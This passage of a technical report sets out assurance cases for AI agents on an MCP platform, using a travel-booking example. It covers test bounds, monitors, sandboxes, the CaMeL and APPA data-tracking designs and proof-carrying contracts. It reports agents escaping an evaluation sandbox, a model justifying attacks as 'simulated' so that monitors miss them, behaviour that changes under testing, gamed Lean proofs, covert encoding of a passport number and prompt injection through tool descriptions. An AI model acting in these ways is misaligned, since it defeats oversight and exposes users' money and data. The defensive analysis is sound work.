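These results can all be correct, because the tests used different tasks and definitions of failure. The travel platform's operator can't predict from them whether Astra would make the booking agent better or worse, but they are a good reason to stop relying on test results from the old model.

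A model may also have a clean record because it was unable to carry out an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable successor might overcome. Help Net Security reports that on AISI's simulated company network, Sol failed every time, while Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

### The bound as a claim in the case

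OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An assurance case can allow for this by naming the settings its claim covers. For the booking agent, the claim might be: "We have 95% confidence that version 4.2, using the model, instructions and tools listed in its component case, exceeds the approved total in at most 1% of bookings in the three tested countries, provided nobody is trying to manipulate it."

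The operator then has to support each condition separately.

| Condition | Possible support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs resemble real use | Trips drawn at random from past requests | The platform starts selling longer trips |
| No attacker chooses the inputs | The host forwards emails only from listed senders | A listed hotel forwards a malicious email |
| Runs are independent | 300 different trips, with a result for each | All the trips use the same payment company |
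| The agent behaves the same in tests and in use | Test requests that look exactly like real ones | The agent's reasoning mentions a test |
| The tested version is in use | A record of the agent and model version for each booking | The model's developer updates it without notice |

The claim covers only the booking agent, and combining its failure rate with those of other components takes further assumptions.

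In their study of confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues distinguish a probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for that claim. If a forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, people can still ask how reliable the forecaster is. Here, "at most 1% of bookings" is part of the claim, while doubts about whether the test trips were realistic reduce confidence in the argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer may have to choose between a very strong claim with less confidence and a weaker, numerical claim with more. With testing alone, the agency can make only the numerical claim, because no number of clean runs can show that its agent never overspends.

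More runs can't compensate for doubtful conditions. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one condition in the table is false. If it adds the 5% doubt remaining from the test, it can have 75% confidence in the claim. Running ten times as many tests would lower the bound from 1% to 0.1% but leave the 20% unchanged.

Prior knowledge can strengthen the bound. Suppose a short, conventional program inside the agent adds up prices and fees. After reviewing that program, but before any tests, the operator is 90% sure that the agent overspends at most once in 10,000 bookings. Bayes' rule combines this belief with the 300 clean runs. To be cautious, the operator can assume that the other 10% of its belief lies just above the new bound, b, where it would do the most damage. For 95% confidence, the first possibility must then be 19 times as likely as the second:

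- 0.9 × 0.9999^300 = 19 × 0.1 × (1 − b)^300.

This gives a bound of 0.26%, about a quarter of the original. If the operator had been only 50% sure beforehand, the bound would be 0.99%, hardly better than testing alone. The improvement depends on a convincing review, and the reviewer shouldn't have relied on the same 300 runs, or the operator would count that evidence twice.

Monitoring the agent after admission adds evidence from runs on real inputs. After 10,000 clean bookings, the bound would fall to 0.03% if the conditions still held and the monitor could detect every overspend. If it detected only 80% of them, the bound would be nearly 0.04%. But monitoring can't provide evidence about failures the monitor can't detect, such as the travel agency passing on a passport.

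A monitor can also stop some failures before they cause harm. If it blocked 90% of overspends before payment, a 1% overspend rate would fall to 0.1%. The operator would have to test the monitor on the kinds of mistake the agent makes, including those an attacker causes. Birhan and colleagues tried scanners that checked user requests, tool descriptions and tool responses. Together, these reduced the average success rate of eight attack types by 48.8%, but they had no effect on attacks that bypassed the scanned text. Blocking a harmful response also can't reverse the tool call that produced it.

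Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also fail to flag misbehaviour when the reasoning makes it seem acceptable. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with false claims that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in a similar incident at the company. A monitor that compares each charge with the remaining budget doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, but it has to make the comparison before the money leaves the account.

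## Limits the platform can enforce whatever a component does

An enforced limit is a restriction that the host platform imposes and that holds whatever the component tries to do. One example is a check that compares each charge with the remaining budget before any money leaves. With this check in place, the operator needs to know that the booking agent has no other way to spend the family's money, but doesn't need to know how often the agent makes mistakes, whether it recognises tests or whose interests it serves.

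### The argument from mediation

Mediation means routing every action of a component through a check that it cannot bypass. An argument that relies on it has three premises:

- every route to the protected resource passes through the check;
- the check works as designed, and the component can't alter it or its records;
- the check's rule refuses every action that would break the property.

If the property is true at the start, it is still true after the first action that the check lets through, and after the next, and so on. For the travel platform's spending claim, let c be the total committed so far, including fees, p the price of the next booking and f the highest fee the payment company can charge on it, as a fraction of the price. The host allows the booking only if:

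- c + p × (1 + f) ≤ 2,000 EUR.

The total starts at zero, and no permitted booking can take it above 2,000 EUR, however badly the agent chooses. The reasoning also requires that only checked actions can change the total, so the payment company must not raise its fee on existing bookings above f.

Each premise becomes a claim in the assurance case, with its own evidence and defeaters.

| Premise | Evidence for the spending claim | Possible defeater |
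|---|---|---|
| Every route passes the check | The agent has no card number, and the payment server accepts only instructions that the host has signed | A hotel still has the family's card details from last year |
| The check works as designed | Review and tests of the budget program, which runs outside the agent's sandbox | Two bookings arrive together, and the program compares both with the same remaining budget |
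| The rule refuses every breaking action | The formula above | The formula leaves out a tax that hotels collect on arrival |

None of these claims is about the agent's character or abilities. Ciliberto and colleagues stress the advantage of this in their own system, where the operator can justify the assumptions once, before choosing an agent, and reuse that justification for every agent that runs under those conditions.

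An MCP host intercepts only the messages between the model and the server, so a component can act without passing its check. The model never connects to a data source directly. The host intercepts each request to use a tool and can ask a person or a program to approve it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) reports that human approval is the main defence in this arrangement and often the only one. But a server installed on the user's machine is an ordinary program, and it can open files and network connections that appear in no message. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, distinguishes between a gateway, which controls what an agent may call, and a sandbox, which controls what it can do. An operator that has only the gateway can't claim to mediate everything an installed component does.

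### What a monitor can decide from the steps so far

No monitor can enforce every rule, even if it observes every step a program takes. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that watches a program run and stops it before it takes a forbidden step. The monitor has a record of the program's past steps, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an identifiable step and nothing afterwards can undo it. The 2,000 EUR spending limit meets both conditions, because the violation happens at the booking that takes the total over the limit and no later step can undo it.

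A monitor can't enforce "the agent eventually obtains the visa", because the visa could always arrive later. Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect a violation but not prevent one, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the agent.

Whether a monitor can enforce the passport claim depends on how the claim is worded. It can enforce "the agent sends the passport file only to the consulate", because it can see each sending. It can't directly enforce "nobody else learns anything from the passport". An agent could reveal the family's nationality by searching for one museum instead of another, but that search is a leak only if the agent would have searched differently with a different passport, which can't be determined from the record of a single run. Systems that track data therefore enforce a stricter rule and treat anything the agent produces after reading the passport as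 if it contained the passport. This prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless searches.

### Eight places to set a limit

A platform can set limits at eight points where a component meets the rest of the system.

| Limit | What it guarantees | What it relies on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | The component can't read or change other programs | The operating system and the sandbox software | A bug lets the component escape |
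| Network egress | The component connects only to listed addresses | A firewall that the component can't reconfigure | A listed address receives data it shouldn't have |
| File access | The component opens only the folders it has permission to use | Correct folder settings | A crafted file path leads outside the folder |
| Custody of credentials | The component never holds the key or password | The host adds the credential itself | A reply or a log contains the credential |
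| Typed inputs and outputs | Every value has a permitted form and size | A narrow format and a strict checker | The component returns a false value in the right form |
| Spending and rate limits | The total stays under a cap | A complete and current count | A payment succeeds but its confirmation gets lost |
| Separation of data from instructions | Outside text can't add steps to the agent's plan | Correct labels on all outside text | One program passes outside text to another as an instruction |
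| Stop control | No new action starts after the stop | Control over every running copy | The harm is already done, or an action is under way |

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine, with quotas on processor time, memory and disk space. The server should be able to write only to designated directories and connect only to approved endpoints. It also shouldn't inherit the host's credentials or environment variables, which are settings that programs pass to one another and that often contain keys.

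For the same reason, AAIF wants the gateway to handle authentication so that secrets never reach MCP servers. On the travel platform, the host keeps the payment key and signs each instruction itself. This prevents the booking agent from stealing the key, but the agent can still misuse it if the host signs whatever the agent asks. The host therefore has to check the amount and the recipient before signing. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lists credentials that a system accidentally forwards with a request among the risks of MCP, so the operator should search replies and logs for them.

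Typed outputs stop a component from returning planted instructions if the format leaves no room for sentences. If the itinerary skill can return only a museum's number from a fixed list and an opening hour between 0 and 23, it can't return "send the passport to this address", though it can still return the wrong museum. A narrow format can also carry a secret. Three choices from a list of 1,024 museums can encode any nine-digit passport number, because 1,024³ is slightly more than a billion. If the host then looks up those museums on an outside website, someone there who knows the code could read the number.

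Spending limits work only if the host counts payments correctly when something goes wrong. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, acknowledge this problem in their own system, which records whatever outcome the tool reports for each action. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the payment is missing from the record. An agent that tries again could pay twice while its recorded spending stays within the limit. The host should therefore deduct the amount before sending the instruction and restore it only when the payment company confirms that the payment failed. It should also give each instruction a unique number so that the company can recognise a repeat.

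In *WriteGuard*, a post from the internet company Cloudflare, Roe-Meschke and Johnson use an imagined case to show why a platform needs rate limits. An engineer called Joe has several agents working in the background, and one of them has a cleanup instruction that is slightly too broad. It starts closing bug tickets at noon and has closed thousands by four o'clock. Joe has permission to close every one of them. A cap of 20 closures an hour would have limited the agent to 80 in that time.

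The same story shows that a stop control needs each agent to have its own identity. The tickets all carry Joe's name, so his colleagues take half an hour to work out which agent to stop. They then have to separate its closures from the ones Joe made by hand. With separate identities, they could have stopped the agent at once and listed what it had done. Stopping a remote agent is less complete than stopping an installed program. The travel platform can cancel the booking agent's access, but the agent keeps running on the agency's machines with whatever information it already has.

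### AgentBound: making a component's declaration binding

SkillFortify checks a skill's declared capabilities before the skill runs, but nothing enforces the declaration afterwards. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) enforces such declarations as limits on MCP servers.

A server comes with a manifest, a file listing the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When an agent starts the server, the user replaces each general capability with a specific permission, such as one folder or one web address. AgentBound aborts if the agent asks for a permission the manifest doesn't cover. Otherwise, AgentBound starts the server in a container with only the permitted folders and environment variables. It looks up the permitted addresses, adds them to the container's firewall and blocks all other connections. The server's code doesn't need to change.

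Bühler and colleagues first wrote a malicious server that tried to steal a key for logging in to other computers. Without restrictions, it succeeded. When they blocked its network access, it read the key but couldn't send it, and when they also restricted its file access, it couldn't read the key at all. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that tried to use files, commands or addresses beyond the server's permissions. One came from a fake Google Maps server that assembled the attacker's address from number codes while running. A scanner that searches source code for suspicious addresses could miss this, but the firewall blocks the connection regardless of how the server produced the address.

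The successful attacks did not need to break a limit. One server provided the time, but its description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker whenever the model used a different server's payment tool. Another server had a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a database the server was allowed to use. Fourteen servers are too few to estimate how often real attacks would succeed, but the design explains why attacks can succeed without breaking a limit.

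The mediation argument for AgentBound relies on Docker, the container software, and on the parts of the Linux kernel that isolate containers. It also has a gap during installation. The container installs the server's package before turning on the firewall, because it has to download the package, so any code that runs during installation could contact any address. An operator could close this gap by installing the package in a separate container that has no access to private data.

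AgentBound has little effect on speed, adding a few hundred milliseconds when a server starts and less than one millisecond to an average operation. Bühler and colleagues didn't measure whether agents complete fewer tasks. The nearest evidence comes from a test of their tool for writing manifests automatically. They compared its output with manifests that two of them wrote by hand for 48 servers. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries (96.5%), but the 29 disagreements affected 20 of the servers. In 23 of the disagreements, the tool had left out a capability that the researchers considered necessary. If the researchers were right, part of the server would have stopped working until somebody corrected the manifest.

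### CaMeL and APPA: tracking where data came from

A container can block the booking agent's access to the passport file, but it can't distinguish a message the family requested from one prompted by a hotel's email. CaMeL, a 2025 design, separates the two by dividing the agent between two models. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside text. It writes a short program that lists the steps in advance. The other model reads outside text but has no tools.

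If the family asks the platform to book the cheapest of three hotel offers that arrived by email, the planning model writes a program that fetches the emails, uses the reading model to find the cheapest offer and books that hotel. If one email also says "send the passport to this address", the instruction has no effect on the plan, because the planning model never receives the email. A deceptive email could still cause the reading model to choose an expensive hotel. CaMeL therefore also records where each value in the program came from, and the operator can add rules about which values each tool accepts, such as requiring that the recipient of any document come from the family's own request.

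*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on five models, with 949 attempted prompt injections for each combination of model and defence. Every agent in a group had its own CaMeL, with no rules about values, so the test covers only the protection of the plan. CaMeL cut the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's strength. The benchmark therefore can't show whether CaMeL would protect the strongest models from attackers who adapt.

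In theory, outside text cannot change the plan, so even 0.2% needs an explanation. In every successful attack, one agent passed outside text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent's planning model treated it as a request from its user. Each agent's own check worked, but no check covered this route between agents.

CaMeL's protection makes agents considerably less useful. On 112 multi-step tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for groups of agents, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. One reason is that the planning model has to write its program before it receives any results, so it needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to all the tool descriptions. On a platform with thousands of components, the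 providers would have to supply them, and an update that changed a format could break the agent's plan.

APPA leaves the agent as a single model and attaches a label to everything in its conversation. A label (R, t) consists of R, the set of people who may read the data, and t, how far the operator trusts the source. When the agent combines data with labels (R1, t1) and (R2, t2), the result has this label:

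- (R1 ∩ R2, min(t1, t2)).

When an agent combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted item. For example, if the agent reads a passport that only the family and the consulate may see, and then reads an untrusted website, the platform labels everything the agent writes afterwards as both private and untrusted, and that label can only become more restrictive.

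APPA checks the label twice. Before a call, it works out what the label would be once the tool has read its data, because some tools read and send in a single call. If APPA checked only the current label, such a tool could email a confidential ledger to an outsider before the label showed that the data was confidential. When the tool replies, APPA checks the actual result before adding it to the agent's conversation.

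An agent under such a system can easily get stuck, because reading one untrusted website may leave it unable to make any booking that requires trusted data. Kravchenko and colleagues' main contribution is a set of methods that let the agent continue. The agent can send a disposable copy of itself to read the website, and the copy returns only values in a narrow format that the agent fixed beforehand. The operator still has to decide whether to trust those values, because the format doesn't ensure that they are true. The agent can also ask an approved person or program to authorise one exact call, and the authorisation covers only that call.

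On 20 simulated office workflows, agents with APPA completed 88% to 90% of the tasks, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded. Comparable agents without enforcement completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of their runs. Keeping the difference in completed tasks this small depends on the disposable copies and the suggestions of what to do after a refusal. In tests with one of the models, completion fell to 56.5% without the copies and to 35% without the suggestions. No attack succeeded in either case, so removing these features brought no measured gain in security.

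Across three models on a second benchmark, APPA completed only 71 of 150 runs of tasks that involved an agent's memory, while one configuration of an older system, FIDES, completed all 150. But that configuration did not check what passed from memory to the user. When the instructions encouraged agents to obey text they came across during a task, 103 of 150 attacks on memory tasks succeeded against it.

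Kravchenko works for Archestra, a vendor of software for AI agents, and the team designed both APPA and the office workflows. The team's 1,320 runs without a successful attack are also weaker evidence than 1,320 independent tests would be, because they repeat only 44 task designs. If all runs of a design had the same outcome, the 95% upper bound on the rate of successful attacks would be 6.6%, not 0.2%. The argument from mediation supports APPA more strongly, but it holds only if the operator has labelled every tool correctly.

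### What these limits leave open

The platform can't check what happens to data once it reaches a provider's server. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which tests security rules for MCP platforms, notes a related gap, that permitting a particular call doesn't establish whether an ordinary-looking argument contains something private. The host could search outgoing messages for the passport number, but Badhe and Tiwari's list of attacks on skills includes transforming data before sending it so that a monitor won't recognise it, and writing the number backwards might be enough. The dependable limit is on what the component receives. The payment company needs only an amount and a card, so the platform can withhold the passport number.

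A check on format also can't establish that a reply is true. The booking agent could return a correctly formatted confirmation number for a room it never booked. The operator can sometimes ask the hotel directly, through a connection the agency doesn't control. Otherwise, the claim "the family has a room" depends on the agency's word, even if every enforced limit works.

Permitted actions can also do harm. The booking agent needs permission to cancel hotels, but cancelling the family's only room the night before the trip could ruin it. Ciliberto and colleagues explain why rules about actions tend to miss such cases. A car crash is easy to recognise, but listing every situation in which braking, steering or accelerating would cause one is very hard. Anyone writing a permission policy has to make that kind of list in advance. Where possible, the operator should state the outcome it wants to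 prevent, such as "the family has no room for tonight", and have the host check whether a cancellation would cause it.

The remaining gap is the text that a component sends to the host's own model. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes an attack called line jumping, in which a malicious server hides instructions in its tool descriptions. The model reads these descriptions when the server connects, so they can steer it even if it never calls the server's tools. Asking the user to approve each call therefore doesn't prevent the attack. The time server that AgentBound failed to stop worked in much the same way.

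CaMeL doesn't automatically close this gap either, because its planning model reads the tool descriptions along with the user's request, and its guarantee assumes both can be trusted. That assumption is reasonable when the operator writes the descriptions, but on a platform with third-party components it would let any provider add text to the input of the one model that CaMeL is supposed to protect. The operator should therefore write or review every description itself and refuse changes until someone has read them.

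### Containment as a claim that can be false

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The operator therefore has to support the claim that the sandbox contains the component with evidence, as with any other claim in the assurance case. This evidence can include the sandbox's exact settings, the operating system version and the results of attempts to break out. If a weak model fails to break out, that is poor evidence that a stronger one would also fail.

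A second limit helps only if the same failure wouldn't defeat both. In Bühler and colleagues' test, blocking the network was enough to prevent the theft of the key, and restricting files was a further safeguard. But the same container enforced both limits, so a component that escaped the container would have escaped both limits. If each limit failed 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would fail together once in 10,000 times, but if every failure were an escape from the container, both would fail together 1% of the time, as often as one limit alone.

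The travel platform could get a more independent limit by paying with a card that the bank caps at 2,000 EUR. An agent that escaped from its sandbox and took over the host still couldn't raise the bank's cap. It could exceed the family's limit in other ways, such as booking a hotel that bills later, so the operator shouldn't rest the whole spending claim on the card. Similarly, the platform could keep the passport file on a separate machine that sends it only to the consulate. The best protection against an escape is to keep anything valuable out of the component's reach, so that a sandbox bug can't expose it.

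### Whether tight limits make components useless

One objection is that every limit takes away some of what people connect components to do. The figures partly support this. Of the 296 popular MCP servers that Bühler and colleagues studied, 83.1% appeared to need outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files. A platform that prohibited both would be very safe, but few of its components would work. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* also found that strict permissions can block harmless variations. If the operator derives permissions from one correct way of doing a task, they may block an agent that finds another.

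A limit doesn't make a component less useful if the component doesn't need what the limit forbids. The itinerary skill, for example, can plan museum visits without the passport or the payment key. Limits on the booking agent are more restrictive, because its usefulness depends on negotiating in free text, committing money and changing its plans. If the operator requires a person to approve each of these steps, the agent may save the family little work compared with booking the hotels themselves.

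How the operator words a limit can matter as much as how strict it is. Suppose the operator divided the 2,000 EUR budget equally among the three nights. The agent could then spend at most about 667 EUR a night, so it could not book hotels at 900, 500 and 400 EUR, although they total 1,800 EUR before fees. A limit on the total also prevents the agent from spending more than 2,000 EUR, but leaves the choice of hotels to the agent.

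For some claims, even a well-chosen limit makes the platform much less useful, and the operator has to weigh that loss against the harm the limit prevents. A 13-point drop in completed tasks would be hard to justify for museum recommendations. It might be acceptable for an agent that handles passports, since the family can book a hotel by hand but can't undo the disclosure of passport details to a stranger. The operator can also apply the stricter limit only to tasks that involve the passport and use less restrictive limits for the rest.

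The host's limits block some safe actions, largely because the host has to decide each case itself, quickly and with a fixed rule. A rule simple enough for that will often refuse a safe action because it can't establish that the action is safe. The agent may have the information needed to show this, and the host could allow the action if the agent supplied a machine-checkable proof.

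## Requiring a proof before each action

In the 1990s, computer scientists developed proof-carrying code, a method that lets a host safely run a program from an unknown supplier by requiring the supplier to prove that the program is safe. The host first publishes a safety policy. The section *Proof-Carrying Code* in a paper on extending an operating system's core explains that this policy formally defines safety and specifies how programs may interact with the host. The supplier then proves that its program obeys the policy and sends the proof with the program.

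The host needs two tools, according to IMDEA Software, a research institute. One works out which statements would be enough to show that the program obeys the policy, and the other checks the supplier's proofs of them. Unlike a signature, these proofs concern what the program does. Necula stresses in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the host can make these checks quickly, without using cryptography or consulting anyone else.

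Ciliberto and colleagues apply this division of work to an agent's individual actions. In their system, Proof-Carrying Contracts (PC2), an agent must supply a proof with every tool call. PC2 is the most developed attempt so far at guarantees that hold whichever agent is running, though it is a design supported by theorems and has no track record as a product. Its "contract" is a formal agreement about what the agent does, made between the person who delegates a task and the party whose agent carries it out. An assurance contract, by contrast, joins two parts of an argument.

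Most systems that guard tool calls are policy engines, which decide what to allow. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) describes an open-source example by the security engineer Niels Provos. The user writes principles in plain English, and a language model translates them into rules. A trusted process compares each tool call with the rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. Someone still has to make sure that the rules permit nothing harmful. IronCurtain uses generated test cases and other automated checks to look for gaps, but these may miss some. PC2 has no such rules, because the agent has to show that each action it proposes is safe.

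### One call, step by step

The agent works inside the Airlock, a sandbox with open software. Before signing, the family and the travel agency use remote attestation to confirm which version is running. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300 EUR fee, and the agent can act on the world only through the tools in the agreement. Besides the spending and passport limits, the original travel agreement requires every booked hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A language model with a fixed prompt gives the ratings.

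A call then goes through five steps:

1. The Airlock reads the current records and shows the agent the part it may see, called the view.
2. The agent proposes a tool call and attaches a proof.
3. The Airlock forms the statement that the proof has to establish, using the agreement, a model of the tool and the view.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes exactly that statement.
5. If it does, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason and can try again.

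The tool's model describes every state that the call could lead to. Let s be the state of the records before the call. D(s, s′) means that the model allows the call to reach state s′, and C(s) means that s satisfies the agreement's terms. For a view v, the statement to prove, or obligation, is:

- for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s), at least one s′ has D(s, s′), and every such s′ has C(s′).

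"Active" means that the agreement has started and hasn't ended. The agent can't see everything, so the proof covers every state that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. The states s′ include those during a call, so the agent can't exceed the budget briefly and then correct it. The condition requires "at least one" outcome because, if the model allowed none for some call, "every outcome is safe" would be trivially true, and the agent could run a call that nobody had analysed.

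Suppose the agent has committed 900 EUR for the first night and 500 EUR for the second, and now proposes to book a room at 650 EUR for the third. In the model, the ledger either stays unchanged or increases by 650 EUR. The increase would bring the total to 2,050 EUR, so the obligation is false and the agent can't prove it. The agent could still book a suitably rated room for up to 600 EUR.

An email then arrives, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport to be sent to a new address. If the agent tries to comply, it has to prove that the new address is an approved recipient. The consulate is the only approved recipient, so the Airlock rejects the call. It does this without detecting the attack, and the agent may still treat the email as genuine. The agent also can't paste the passport into another message, because it never receives the contents.

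Finally, the agent asks for the agency's fee while the visa is still pending. The payment tool's model allows an outcome only if the records show a confirmed room for each of the three nights and a granted visa. The agent therefore can't prove that the call has any allowed outcome, so the Airlock blocks it. Once the consulate grants the visa, the same request succeeds and the Airlock releases the 300 EUR without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass first, the family gets the money back.

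It matters that the Airlock forms the statement itself, because an agent that could choose the statement might prove something true but irrelevant. It could also redefine the notation so that the written obligation simply meant "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents exploited notation this way in a system that accepted proofs in Lean, the proof language PC2 uses. *SafeVerify*, a tool that compares submitted Lean proofs with a specification, guards against related tricks, such as adding an axiom that makes the proof easy.

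Finding a proof takes time, and the records may change in the meantime. The Airlock therefore repeatedly runs a control routine, which ends the agreement if waiting longer might break its terms. Each request includes a limit on how many rounds of this routine may pass before the call runs, and the proof must cover every change that could happen in those rounds. If more rounds pass, the request expires and the agent needs a new proof.

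### What a proof allows that a rule can't

For the travel budget, proofs give the agent little extra freedom, because the obligation reduces to a budget check that a policy engine could make just as well. But the engine's author would have to work out that check from the agreement, while the Airlock derives the obligation automatically.

The difference grows when the obligation is harder to decide. Suppose the family lets the agent run its own program on their documents, as long as the program's output doesn't depend on the passport number. A monitor can't check this from a single run, and no algorithm can decide it for every program. But a competent programmer could often prove it for a short program, and the Airlock would only need to check the proof.

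Ciliberto and colleagues show that this is a general limit on policy engines. Given the same models and view, a safe rule never permits a call whose obligation is false. If it also permitted every call whose obligation is true, evaluating it would decide every obligation. When no program can decide every obligation, every safe policy engine must refuse some safe calls. The Airlock can accept any of those calls for which the agent finds a proof.

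An operator can use both methods. Once somebody proves that a rule is safe, the agent can apply that result to prove that each call the rule permits is safe. The German article *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* reports that in August 2026 Google announced a framework that checks access rules against every possible input instead of a few test cases. In one example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a port up to 80 or one above 1024. Port 443 is a counterexample that a few tests might miss. Such a check can establish what a rule permits, but whether a permitted payment stays within the family's budget still depends on what the payment tool does.

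### Coverage, fidelity and adequacy

An accepted proof is about records and models, but the family cares about its actual money and passport. Ciliberto and colleagues connect the two with three conditions. Let w be the situation in the world, and let ρ(w, s) mean that the records s describe w correctly, in a sense the parties have agreed. E(s, s′) means that running the call can really take the records from s to s′, including changes that the call didn't cause. Safe(w) means that the world is as the parties want it. The conditions are:

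- coverage: if the model allows the call in s, then E(s, s′) implies D(s, s′);
- fidelity: if ρ(w, s) holds and an allowed call can take (w, s) to (w′, s′), then ρ(w′, s′) holds;
- adequacy: ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply Safe(w).

Coverage means that the tool's model includes every change that can occur, though it may also include changes that never do. Fidelity means that the records stay correct as the world changes. Adequacy means that if a correct description of the world satisfies the agreed terms, the world is safe.

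The proof first shows that every state in the model satisfies the terms. Coverage then shows that the real state of the records is one of the states in the model, fidelity shows that the records describe the world, and adequacy shows that the world is safe. The next call starts from that state. The argument also needs a correct starting point, so the Airlock's control routine must begin the agreement only when the terms hold and the records are accurate.

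The payment ledger provides an example. For each payment instruction j, let r_j be the limit in the Airlock's ledger, u_j the limit that the payment company has issued and a_j the amount charged so far. The parties agree that the ledger describes the world correctly if:

- a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j for every j.

The agreement keeps the sum of the r_j at or below 2,000 EUR, so the sum of the a_j can't exceed that amount either, which establishes adequacy. Fidelity depends on the Airlock recording each limit before it sends the instruction, and on the payment company never charging more than the limit.

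Each condition can fail even if all the agent's proofs are correct. Coverage fails if a booking adds one entry to the ledger in the model, but the real software adds a second entry when it retries after a lost connection. A booking that should have raised the total from 1,400 to 1,900 EUR then raises it to 2,400 EUR. Fidelity fails if the payment company adds a 6% fee to an instruction with a limit of 900 EUR and charges 954 EUR. Adequacy fails if the family wants 2,000 EUR to cover the whole trip, including a tax it pays in cash at the hotel, because the ledger never included cash.

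Fidelity also depends on what the parties take a record to mean. A booking record that means "the hotel confirmed this room on Monday" stays true after a cancellation on Tuesday, but one that means "the hotel is holding this room" becomes false. The second meaning matters more to the family, because the agency collects its fee when the records show three bookings. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording an expiry time with each confirmation, so that the record means the room is held only until then. This still relies on the hotel keeping its promise, because authenticating the confirmation shows only who sent it.

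### Why isolation lets one argument serve every agent

E describes everything that can happen during a call, including anything the agent does by itself. If the booking agent could pay hotels directly or delete ledger entries, coverage and fidelity would depend on which agent was running. The operator could study that agent's behaviour, but would have to repeat the study for each new version. It could instead write a model that allows for anything any agent might do, but that model would include breaches of the agreement during every call, so the agent could never prove an obligation and the Airlock would refuse everything.

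Ciliberto and colleagues avoid both by isolating the agent. It can reason, write proofs and send requests, but nothing else it does can change the world, the records or a running tool. A tool receives only the input that the Airlock fixed at the start of the call.

Now take any run of a tool while some agent is active, and delete the agent's own steps. None of those steps changed the world, the records or the tool, and the other steps didn't depend on them. What is left is a run that could have happened with no agent present. If E_α describes what can happen with agent α present and E_0 what can happen without any agent, then:

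- E_α(s, s′) implies E_0(s, s′), for every agent α.

The same holds for changes to the world. An operator that establishes coverage and fidelity with no agent running has therefore established them for every agent, including one an attacker has taken over. This is PC2's most useful result for an assurance case. If the travel agency replaced the model inside its booking agent, all the agent's test results would become invalid, but the safety argument would still hold.

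The drawback is that the agent has to run inside the Airlock. The travel agency would have to move its booking agent there and cut the agent's other connections, except perhaps one to the company that hosts the agent's model. That company would see whatever the agent sends it, such as the family's dates and hotels, so the parties have to decide whether it may receive this information. However, an agent can keep some direct access if the models cover everything it could do with that access.

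### What the parties still have to trust

PC2 keeps two premises of the argument from mediation: every action passes through the check, and the check works. An agent that escaped from the Airlock would therefore defeat PC2, just as it would defeat an ordinary spending limit. PC2 replaces only the third premise, that the rule refuses every harmful action, with a proof that the requested action is harmless.

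The parties therefore have to trust the checker. In Lean, this is a relatively small program called the kernel, and an operator can reduce the risk of a bug by requiring several independent checkers to accept each proof. If they all examine the same statement, one sound checker is enough to block an invalid proof. The parties must also trust the rest of the Airlock to run exactly the call that the agent proved safe, because even a perfect checker can't prevent someone from changing the amount of a payment after the check.

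Besides the Airlock, the guarantee also depends on the tool models and the services they describe. A payment company that exceeds its limits or a hotel that drops a confirmed booking can break the guarantee, and no proof from the agent can prevent that. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record, before they sign, who is responsible for each of these assumptions.

The paper's definitions and proofs are also written in Lean 4, so a computer can check that the theorems follow from the stated assumptions. The published code lists those assumptions and identifies which of the paper's results each proof supports. Checking the proofs this way makes a mathematical mistake much less likely, but it can't show that a real payment company keeps to its limits.

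The program that people run can also differ from the one a theorem describes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which language model produced a reply. The system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code, and its developers don't promise that the three agree. Somebody has to check by reading the Lean statements by hand. An operator that cites PC2's theorems in an assurance case should have someone do the same for the Airlock.

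Nobody knows yet how practical PC2 is, because Ciliberto and colleagues don't report how long agents take to find proofs, how often they fail or what resources the search uses. Lean's existing automation can handle routine arithmetic, such as checking the travel budget. Harder obligations may need a separate AI system that specialises in proofs. For some obligations, the search may not find a proof before the request expires, in which case the agent can't act even if the action is safe.

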